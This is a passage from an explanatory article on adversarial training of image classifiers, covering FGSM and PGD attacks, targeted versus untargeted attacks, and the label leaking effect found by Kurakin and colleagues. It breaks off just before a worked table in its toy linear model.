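# Targeted and Untargeted Attacks in Adversarial Training, and the Label Leaking Effect

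## What is adversarial training, and what does the attack inside it do?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model robust to small, deliberate changes in its inputs. During training, an attack alters each input so that the current model does badly on it, and the model then learns from the altered input with its correct label. Most research on adversarial training concerns image classifiers. The method remains the most widely used strategy for making neural networks robust, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

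An image classifier takes the pixel values $x$ of an image and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the model's prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is on an image whose true class is $y$, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$. It is close to zero when the model gives the true class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

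Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights (how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly) and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, and an attacker can use it to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

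*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known illustration. The network GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Shifting the pixels by an amount matching the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store changed the classification to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence, though the two images look the same to a person. The loss on the label "panda" rose from about 0.55 to at least 4.96, because at most 0.7% of the probability was left for "panda". The network classified the added pattern on its own as a nematode, with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a faint picture of a gibbon.

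An altered image of this kind is called an adversarial example. Some researchers use the term only for images that the model misclassifies. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) use "adversarial image" for any image an attack produces, even if the model still classifies it correctly. A model's accuracy on adversarial images is meaningful only under this broader definition.

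### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images and labels, and $\delta$ for the change to the image. The condition under the "max" is the budget, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108 under a budget of 8.

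The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the change to the input, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. The attacker moves after the defender, so it can tailor the attack to the current weights.

Adversarial training runs as a loop. The training program draws a batch of images, attacks each one using the current weights, computes the loss on the altered images with their true labels, and updates the weights. It then attacks the next batch using the updated weights. Recipes differ in how much they rely on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 16 images in every batch of 32 and gave those 16 a relative weight of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked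 images.

Adversarial training finds the worst change to an input first, then updates the weights as if that change were fixed, even though it depends on the weights. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient taken at the maximising point. Strictly, the theorem does not apply, because it requires an exact maximum and a smoother function than most neural networks compute. Mądry and colleagues still found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training. But the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* warns that the procedure works only about as well as the attack solves the inner problem of finding the worst change. With a weak attack, training minimises something other than the worst-case loss.

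Adversarial training with a good attack can make a network much more resistant to attack. The tutorial trains two identical small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A 20-step attack causes errors on about 71% of the test images after ordinary training, but on only 2.8% after adversarial training. MNIST is an easy case, and results on photographs are much worse.

### Why the attack only approximates the worst case

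In practice, adversarial training only approximates the inner maximum. For a deep network, the loss is a function of many thousands of pixel values and has many separate peaks, and finding the worst change is NP-hard, as de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Make Some Noise*. Exact methods exist for small networks, but they require solving an integer program with as many variables as the network has hidden units, and training would need a new solution for every image on every pass through the data. Training therefore uses attacks that follow the gradient to try to get close to the maximum.

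The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the cheapest of these. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by pretending that the loss is a linear function of the pixels near the image:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

Each pixel now contributes its own term to the sum, and each $\delta_i$ must lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The best choice is to move every pixel by the full budget, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

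$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This sum can grow with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays tiny, which largely explains the panda example. Random noise of the same size is a poor attack because pixels that move at random raise the loss about as often as they lower it, and the effects mostly cancel. Training on noise is a correspondingly weak defence. In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training on random noise reduced this only to 86.2%, while FGSM training reduced it to 17.9%.

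FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier. For a deep network, it estimates that perturbation from the gradient at a single point, and the estimate is inaccurate wherever the loss curves within the allowed perturbation range.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the bending by taking many small steps and measuring the gradient again after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

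The step size is $\alpha$, and clipping moves any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. (The name includes "descent" because the attack descends the negative of the loss.) On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size $\alpha = 2$ and a budget of $\epsilon = 8$. Without clipping, a pixel that moved in the same direction at every step would change by 14; clipping limits the change to 8. FGSM is PGD with one step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

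To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a rare, much higher peak that gradient methods fail to reach.

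Those random points are an example of a random start, which many versions of PGD include by default. Before computing its first gradient, the attack adds a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each pixel, so each pass through the data produces a different attack on the same image. Without a random start, the first gradient always comes from the original image, and the model can learn a loss surface that is nearly flat there but steep just beside it, so that the attack starts in a useless direction.

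A single-step attack can also use a random start. The program draws noise $\eta$, takes one gradient step from $x+\eta$, and clips the result to the budget. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured the difference this makes on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, testing each trained model with 50-step PGD. The model trained with plain FGSM had 0% accuracy under this attack, and adding the random start raised it to 44%. But accuracy fell back to 0% when they doubled the step size from 8 to 16.

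### What the attacks cost

A natural unit for measuring training compute is the gradient computation, one forward and backward pass through the network. Ordinary training takes one per image to update the weights. FGSM training takes two, one for the attack and one for the update, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes as much compute as two ordinary epochs. PGD training with $N$ steps takes $N$ for the attack and one for the update, so the seven-step version takes eight.

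Wong and colleagues timed both methods on CIFAR-10 with the same engineering speed-ups. Training took about 12 minutes with FGSM and a random start, and about 69 minutes with seven-step PGD. The PGD model was more robust, with 51% accuracy under the test attack against 44%. The extra computing time hardly matters for a small network, but Kurakin and colleagues were training a large one on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, with 50 machines. They tried multi-step attacks during training and found that these required more computation but gave no robustness. They therefore used single-step attacks, the kind on which label leaking appears.

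Researchers are still drawn to single-step methods because they require less computation than multi-step training. Both *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) and *SORA* (2026) start from this problem. *SORA* also identifies the main risk of single-step training, catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack used in training.

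### Two goals for the attacker, one label for the model

FGSM and PGD as written above are untargeted attacks. They raise the loss on the true label and succeed if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack changes the image to lower the loss on a particular wrong class, so that the model predicts that class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions malware detection as a setting where only one direction of error may matter, because an attacker wants a malicious program to pass as benign.

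Adversarial training can use either targeted or untargeted attacks. Suppose a targeted attack alters a photograph of a panda to make the model more likely to classify it as a gibbon. The model then trains on the altered photograph with the label "panda". Training uses the target class only to construct the image, because using it in the weight update as well would teach the model to make the mistake the attacker wanted. Kurakin and colleagues therefore compute the training loss on the true class whichever attack made the image.

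Each training step uses a label twice, once to construct the attack and once to update the weights. The weight update always uses the true label, but the designer can choose whether the attack uses the true label, the model's own prediction, or some other class.

### Clean and adversarial accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. An adversarial accuracy figure means little unless the attack and its budget are also stated.

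Attacks also differ in which model the attacker uses to compute the changes. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the model under test and computes gradients from it. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the changes on a different model and applies them unaltered to the one under test. This often works because networks with different designs or training data tend to fail on the same altered images. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) uses transferred attacks against models whose weights the attacker cannot access. Transferred attacks are one form of black-box attack, meaning an attack by someone who cannot see inside the model.

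Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model shows how far the figure moves with the attack. The budget is 8 throughout.

| Attack on the test images | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The model under test | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The model under test | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The model under test | 45.8% |
| FGSM | A separately trained copy | 67.0% |
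| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | A copy trained on clean images only | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

Every attack lowers accuracy below its level on clean images. More steps do more damage when the gradients come from the model under test or from its separately trained copy. When they come from the copy trained only on clean images, seven-step PGD does slightly less damage than FGSM, and neither does much. White-box attacks do more damage than transferred ones in every comparison, as expected, because an attacker who has the weights can also run the transferred attack.

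That last pattern ought to hold for any attack that works. The budget only limits how much an attacker may change an image, so $\delta = 0$ is always allowed. An ideal attacker who wants wrong answers would leave alone every image that the model already misclassifies. The attack could then only add to the clean errors, so adversarial accuracy could at most equal clean accuracy.

Real attacks are not guaranteed to raise the loss. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full budget, whether or not this helps. Where the loss curves, the step can end at a point with a lower loss than the original image, turning a wrong answer into a right one. A few such cases in a large test set would not be surprising. But when accuracy over the whole set is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, the attack is failing to find the worst case, and the score is not evidence of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues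 observed this with FGSM on ImageNet and named the effect label leaking.

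## How does a targeted attack differ from an untargeted one?

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir formulate untargeted and targeted attacks as the same search, differing only in which predictions count as success. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the one the attacker chose. Every successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted attack. The reverse does not hold, because changing the prediction from one breed of dog to another is a failure if the target was "airplane".

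A one-step targeted attack has almost the same formula as FGSM:

$$x^{\text{tar}} = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,t)\big)$$

Replacing the true label $y$ with the target $t$ and changing the plus sign to a minus turns FGSM into a targeted attack. The attack then lowers the loss on the target, $-\log p_t$, which raises the target's probability. The same two changes make PGD targeted. They also change which classes' scores the attack moves and by how much, as the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows.

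### From logits to pixels

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss on the true class is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_i$. The derivative of the first term is $-1$ for the true class and $0$ for the others. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities, and let $e_y$ be a list with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The untargeted attack pushes the logits along $p - e_y$. For the targeted attack, replacing $y$ with $t$ and reversing the sign gives $e_t - p$.

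An attacker controls pixels and can change the logits only through them. The link is the Jacobian $J$, a table with one row per class, in which row $i$ is the gradient $\nabla_x z_i$ of that class's logit with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the two directions in pixel space are

$$d_{\text{unt}} = J^\top (p - e_y), \qquad d_{\text{tar}} = J^\top (e_t - p),$$

and a one-step attack moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $d$.

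Because the probabilities add up to one, both directions can also take the form of a sum over pairs of classes:

$$d_{\text{unt}} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y), \qquad d_{\text{tar}} = \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_i)$$

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives the form of the targeted attack at the layer just before the logits. The untargeted attack combines moves from the true class toward each wrong class, weighting each move by the probability of the class it leads to. In the targeted attack, every move leads toward the target class and is weighted by the probability of the class it leaves.

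The runner-up, the wrong class with the highest probability, usually dominates the untargeted blend. Because softmax is exponential, a class with a logit 3 lower than the runner-up's gets only about a twentieth of the runner-up's weight. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) points out that an untargeted attack therefore loses nearly all information about unlikely classes, while a targeted attack on an unlikely class $j$ gives it the large weight $1-p_j$. The runner-up may not dominate when many wrong classes share the probability. If a 1,000-class model gives the true class 0.90, the runner-up 0.02 and spreads the remaining 0.08 over the other 998 classes, the runner-up supplies only a fifth of the total weight.

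### A three-class example

Suppose that a model gives three classes the probabilities $p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$ and that class 1 is the true one. Class 2 is then the most confusing class and class 3 the least likely. Subtracting gives the weight that each attack puts on each logit:

| Attack | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Toward the least likely class | −0.90 | −0.08 | 0.98 |
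| Toward the most confusing class | −0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

Each row adds up to zero, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the untargeted row, the runner-up gets 80% of the upward push. The most-confusing-class attack pushes up only class 2, and the least-likely-class attack pushes up only class 3.

These weights determine which way a pixel moves. The next table shows the weights multiplied by the effect of each of three invented pixels on the three logits.

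| Effect of the pixel on logits 1, 2, 3 | Untargeted | Toward the least likely class | Toward the most confusing class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1 | −0.20 (down) | −1.80 (down) | −1.80 (down) |
| 0, 1, −1 | 0.06 (up) | −1.06 (down) | 0.94 (up) |
| 0, −1, 5 | 0.02 (up) | 4.98 (up) | −1.02 (down) |

Brightening the first pixel helps the true class and hurts both wrong ones, so all three attacks darken it. Changing the second pixel helps either class 2 or class 3 and hurts the other, and the untargeted attack changes it in the same direction as the most-confusing-class attack. The third pixel affects class 3 five times as much as class 2. This outweighs the runner-up's fourfold larger weight, so the untargeted attack changes the pixel in the direction that favors class 3.

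### Why the overall scale drops out

All three attacks move every pixel by the same amount, even though the numbers in the untargeted column are much smaller than the others. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number doesn't change the attack.

For an untargeted attack, the model's confidence in the true class only changes such a multiplier. The weights are $1-p_y$ times a list with $-1$ for the true class and, for each wrong class, its share of the remaining probability. For a given Jacobian, therefore, only the relative probabilities of the wrong classes affect the FGSM image. For example, a model with $p = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10)$ has weights $(-0.50, 0.40, 0.10)$, five times those in the example above, so with the same Jacobian FGSM would produce the same image.

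The raw gradients vary greatly in size. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports that, in an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the squared length of the untargeted gradient averaged about 24 on correctly classified test images and about 7,400 on misclassified ones. FGSM discards this difference because it uses only the sign of each gradient component.

An exception occurs in practice when the true class's probability is so close to one that the computer rounds it to one. The untargeted gradient is then exactly zero and has no sign to take. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel for this reason. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction. Yu, Xu and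 colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect on a model built with the same defence. Its accuracy was 79.1% under 100-step PGD with the ordinary loss and 40.1% when they rescaled the logits at each step.

The gradient of a targeted attack on the same confident model does not shrink towards zero, because its weights are close to $-1$ on the true class and $+1$ on the target. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) uses this difference to explain the limits of defensive distillation, a defence that trains the network to produce very large logits for the true class. This shrinks the untargeted gradient towards zero, but the defence is unsuited to stopping targeted attacks. The targeted gradient vanishes instead when the model is nearly certain of the target.

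### The true class enters without being supplied

A targeted attack needs the image, the model and the target, but does not need the true label. When the model is confident and correct, the attack still gets the label indirectly, from the model's prediction. The weight on the true class is $-p_y$, which is then by far the largest negative weight. In the example, the true class receives 92% of the downward push in the least-likely-class attack ($0.90/0.98$) and 98% in the most-confusing-class attack ($0.90/0.92$).

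How much information about the true label enters a targeted attack depends on the model's confidence. With $p = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10)$, the true class's share of the downward push in the least-likely-class attack falls to 56%. At the start of training, a 1,000-class model gives every class a probability of about 0.001, so a targeted attack pushes the true class down about as hard as the other non-target classes. It pushes the true class down harder than the others only as the model learns to recognise it. When the model is wrong, the strongest downward push falls on the class it predicts, unless that class is the target.

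*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* groups targeted attacks with methods that "do not directly access the label". The attack program indeed does not receive the true label, but the perturbation it produces may still contain information about that label. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model can learn to use any such information.

With only two classes, the distinction between the attacks disappears. Let the true class have probability $p_1$ and the other class $1-p_1$. The untargeted weights are $(1-p_1)(-1, 1)$, and the weights toward the other class are $p_1(-1, 1)$. At $p_1 = 0.90$ these are $(-0.10, 0.10)$ and $(-0.90, 0.90)$. They differ only in scale, so the two attacks produce the same image after taking the sign. For a malware detector with the classes "malicious" and "benign", replacing an untargeted attack with one toward the other class therefore makes no difference.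 Avoiding the true label by choosing a target requires at least three classes, and either a model that gives the third class non-negligible probability or a target other than the runner-up.

### Ways to choose the target

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced an early choice of target, the least likely class, for multi-step attacks on ImageNet because untargeted attacks there often produced uninteresting errors, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack makes the model mistake a dog for, say, an airplane. Kurakin and colleagues considered untargeted attacks good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose few classes are all distinct. For one-step adversarial training, they instead said that the target should be unlikely to be the true class. The least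 likely class meets this requirement without using the true label.

A target drawn uniformly at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes is almost always a wrong class, since it matches the true one only once in a thousand draws. With ten classes, it would match for one image in ten unless the program excluded the true label, and the attack would then make the correct answer more likely. Random choice also gives an image different targets on different passes through the training data.

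Wang and Zhang proposed targeting the most confusing class instead. They wanted to avoid the label leaking that untargeted one-step training risks, and they found the least-likely-class attack too weak, probably because a small change can rarely make an image look like a very different class. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained with FGSM and a random start, had 55.8% accuracy under FGSM, 55.4% under the one-step most-confusing-class attack and 75.5% under the one-step least-likely-class attack. The first two figures are nearly equal, as expected from the algebra when the runner-up dominates.

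Targeting the least likely class does not always make an attack weaker, though. On ImageNet models without adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of about 63% to 69% under FGSM and about 69% to 73% under the one-step least-likely-class attack, over similar perturbation budgets. An attack can cause an error without reaching its target because it also lowers the probability of the true class.

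A drawback of Wang and Zhang's choice is that it requires the true label, because the most confusing class is the most probable class other than the true one. The model ranks this class second when it classifies the image correctly and first when it misclassifies it.

The remaining option is to try every wrong class in turn. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) call this a MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. It runs PGD separately for each wrong class $t$ to raise the difference $z_t - z_y$, and succeeds if any run makes the model misclassify the image. In the three-class example, the logit weights would be $(-1, 1, 0)$ for one run and $(-1, 0, 1)$ for the other. This attack explicitly uses the true label. It is designed to miss as few errors as possible, which matters most when testing a finished model.

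### Which errors each attack can find

A model misclassifies an altered image when at least one wrong class has a higher logit than the true class. To find out whether any allowed change does this, an attacker would need the largest value of $z_t - z_y$ over all changes $\delta$ and all wrong classes $t$. The order of the two searches makes no difference:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{t \neq y}\,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y}\,\max_{\delta}\,(z_t - z_y)$$

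The left side describes an ideal untargeted attack, and the right side describes an ideal targeted attack repeated for every wrong class. If an error exists within the budget, some wrong class $t$ scores higher than the true class, and the attack targeting $t$ finds the error. An attack with one fixed target can miss it. Suppose the only error possible within the budget is classifying a panda as a gibbon. Even a perfect search for an image that the model classifies as an airplane will fail, and the model will appear robust on the panda image. A target chosen at random from the 999 wrong ImageNet classes would be "gibbon" about 0.1% of the time.

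The two sides of the equation can differ for real attacks, which follow gradients. Untargeted PGD recomputes its weights at every step, giving more weight to a wrong class that gained probability early, so the run can settle on a class that never overtakes the true one. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has one input and three classes. Increasing the input raises class 1 relative to the true class, but not enough to cause an error within the budget. Decreasing it lets class 2 overtake the true class. An untargeted run that starts at a random point goes the wrong way half the time, so two runs find the error with probability 75%, while one targeted run for each wrong class always finds it.

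Gowal and colleagues then repeated the test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Untargeted PGD with two starts found 96.2% of the existing errors, and 92.4% when only one wrong class was within reach. Targeting each of the two wrong classes found all of them. This is provable for linear models, because each difference $z_t - z_y$ is linear and has no local maxima that are not global, whereas the maximum of several such differences can have one. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and they constructed cases in which untargeted PGD does better.

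Targeting every wrong class during training takes a lot of computation. With ten classes, even a single step toward each wrong class brings the total to ten gradient computations per image, including one for the weight update, compared with eight for seven-step PGD training. With 1,000 classes, the total is 1,000. Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the few wrong classes with the highest logits, which saves computation but loses the guarantee that full coverage provides. One-step training normally uses a single target per image. If that target is random, the model learns from an average over targets, whereas the min-max objective uses the worst one.

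## What is label leaking, and how was it found?

Label leaking occurs when an attack built from the true label puts information about that label into the image, and the model uses that information to classify the image correctly. Kurakin and colleagues found it in 2016 while scaling adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet.

### The ImageNet experiment

The model was Inception v3, a large image classifier from Google. With 32 images on each of the 50 machines, one weight update covered 1,600 images. The attacked half made up only about 23% of the weight in the loss, because each attacked image counted for less than a clean one. Training ran for about 150,000 updates, roughly the point where accuracy stopped improving. The first 10,000 updates used only clean images, mainly so that Kurakin and colleagues could start many experiments from the same partly trained model.

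They had found that a model trained with a single fixed budget became robust only to that budget, so they drew a new one at random for every attacked image. The budgets ranged from 0 to 16, with small ones more common than large ones, and averaged a little under 6.

To show the effect, they compared two models with the same training length and learning rate. They trained and tested one with FGSM and the other with the one-step least-likely-class attack. The test set was ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which neither model had trained on.

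| Attack in training and testing | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step least-likely-class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained model misclassified 23.4% of the clean images but only 11.3% of those altered by FGSM with a budget of 8. Out of 50,000 images, that is about 11,700 errors before the attack and 5,650 after it, so FGSM must have turned at least 6,050 wrong answers into right ones, more than half of the clean errors. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error on each accuracy is only about 0.4 percentage points with 50,000 images. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five most probable classes, also rose, from 93.2% on clean images to between 95.9% and 96.9% on attacked ones.

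The other model's accuracy was 3.9 to 5.3 points lower under attack than on clean inputs, as expected. This doesn't mean the model is robust in general, since a model trained in much the same way, also on the one-step least-likely-class attack, had only 1.5% accuracy under the multi-step version of that attack at a budget of 16. The two models compared in the table differ in both the training attack and the test attack, so the table can't show which of these matters.

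Because of label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues advised against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other attack defined by the true label.

### When a single label counts as leaked

Accuracy over a whole test set can show label leaking only when it is widespread. Kurakin and colleagues also defined it for single images. A label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an attacked image made using the true label, but misclassifies a corresponding attacked version of the same image made without it. This definition does not depend on how the model classifies the clean image. A model can therefore leak many labels and still be less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, as long as the attack causes more errors than the leaked labels correct.

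The definition doesn't specify which label-free attack to use for comparison, and the choice matters. The one-step least-likely-class attack generally caused more errors than FGSM on ImageNet models without adversarial training, so these models must have classified some images correctly under FGSM but incorrectly under the other attack. By the definition, the labels of those images leaked, even though the models had never trained on attacked images. The simpler explanation is that the least-likely-class attack was stronger than FGSM.

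Comparing against the predicted-label attack avoids most of this trouble. When the model classifies the clean image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, so both attacks produce the same altered image and the model gives the same answer. Only images that the model misclassifies when clean can count as leaked. This brings the definition close to the effect in the table, where FGSM corrected thousands of wrong answers.

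Later authors have also used the term more loosely. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes label leaking as higher accuracy under a larger budget than under a smaller one. By that definition, even the model trained on the least-likely-class attack shows slight label leaking, since its accuracy rises from 72.8% at a budget of 2 to 73.4% at 8. Kurakin and colleagues attributed similar rises to label leaking when they tested a model of this kind with several one-step attacks. But if accuracy stays below clean accuracy, such a rise is much weaker evidence of label leaking, because a step that overshoots a nearby peak in the loss would also produce it.

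### Why nobody had noticed on MNIST

Goodfellow had trained networks on FGSM images two years earlier without reporting label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues went back to his MNIST classifier and found that it leaked labels too. It leaked the most at a budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, with 79 labels leaked among the 10,000 test images.

Those 79 images had no visible effect on the overall score because the attack caused far more errors than the leaked labels could correct. In the original experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an average clean error of 0.782%, or about 78 images, while the 17.9% error under FGSM amounts to about 1,790. Kurakin and colleagues confirmed that the classifier made more errors on attacked images than on clean ones at seven budgets from 0.05 to 0.5, so comparing the two error rates would have suggested an ordinary, partly successful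 attack.

The effect is also harder to see on MNIST because accuracy on clean digits is already so high. A model that classifies 99.2% of them correctly can gain at most 0.8 points under attack. On ImageNet, the model misclassified 23.4% of the clean images, so it could gain up to 23.4 points, and FGSM raised its accuracy by about half that amount at a budget of 8.

### The original explanation

Kurakin and colleagues believed that one-step attacks using the true label apply a "very simple and predictable transformation" that the model can learn to recognise. The direction in which FGSM shifts each pixel depends on the label, so a model that learns this pattern can infer the label from the changes and rely less on the original image.

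They supported this with three observations. Other one-step attacks that use the true label also produced the effect, though to a lesser degree. The effect did not appear with attacks that don't use the true label, or with iterative (multi-step) attacks. They suggested that iterative attacks don't produce it because their output is more varied and harder to predict.

One of their iterative attacks, PGD without a random start, uses the true label at every step, so the last observation shows that giving an attack the label is not enough to cause label leaking. Their explanation is a guess, marked with "presumably", and they report no measurement of how varied the altered images were. Unlike FGSM, an iterative attack can also change direction when a step stops being effective, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two differences explains the result.

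Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 a year later. They trained a wide network on FGSM images with a budget of 8, and it reached 90.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. They called this label leaking, but explained it slightly differently, saying that FGSM produces such a restricted set of altered images that the network can overfit to them.

This explanation attributes label leaking to the narrow range of alterations used in training and gives the true label no special role. If it is right, the model might overfit even to a one-step attack that never receives the true label, whereas such an attack should not cause label leaking if the label is the cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not receive true labels, which fits the narrow-range explanation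 better.

Mądry and colleagues also thought FGSM was a reasonable attack to train with when the budget is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar images. But a small budget at test time doesn't prevent label leaking in a model trained with larger budgets. The ImageNet model, trained with budgets up to 16, gained almost ten points of accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 2.

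### A toy model of the effect

A small worked example can show how an attack that follows the gradient ends up helping the model. Take a classifier with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a linear score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

The model predicts $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The product $y f(x)$ is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is $-y\,w$ times a positive number. FGSM keeps only the signs, so the change it makes to the image is

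$$\delta = -\epsilon\, y\, \text{sign}(w).$$

This formula does not depend on the image $x$, so every image of class $+1$ receives the same pattern, $-\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and every image of class $-1$ receives its negative. Anyone who knows the signs of the weights could recover the label from the alteration alone.

A linear model can't exploit this, however, because the attack lowers its margin by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ whatever the weights are. If training reversed the weights to read the pattern correctly, the gradient would reverse too, and FGSM would add the opposite pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

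To use the label, the model needs a score that slopes one way at the clean image and has bent back the other way by the end of the attack's full step. Let $s$ measure how far an input has moved along the pattern $\text{sign}(w)$. It is the average over all pixels of the pixel value times the sign of its weight, shifted so that clean images lie at zero. Treating every clean image as having $s = 0$ is a mild simplification if the signs look random. In a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, the positive and negative terms almost cancel, so the average typically lands within a fraction of one unit of its centre, while FGSM with a budget of 8 moves it by 8.

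Now give the model the curved score

$$f = b + s\left(1 - \frac{2s^2}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $b$ is now the score that the model gives the clean image on the basis of its content. At $s=0$ the slope is 1, so the gradient looks just like that of a linear model, and FGSM moves the input to $s = -y\epsilon$. At that point the bracket equals $1 - 2 = -1$. The score has changed by $+y\epsilon$, and the margin has gone up by $\epsilon$. The attack has made the correct answer more secure.

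A shorter step in the same direction does harm. Moving a fraction $k$ of the budget changes the margin by

$$-k\epsilon\,(1 - 2k^2).$$

The margin is lowest at $k = 1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$, about $0.27\epsilon$ below its clean value. It returns to its clean value at $k = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and any longer step raises it above that value. The next table applies this to two images with a budget of 8. The model misclassifies clean image A, with a margin of −3, and correctly classifies clean image B, with a margin of 1.

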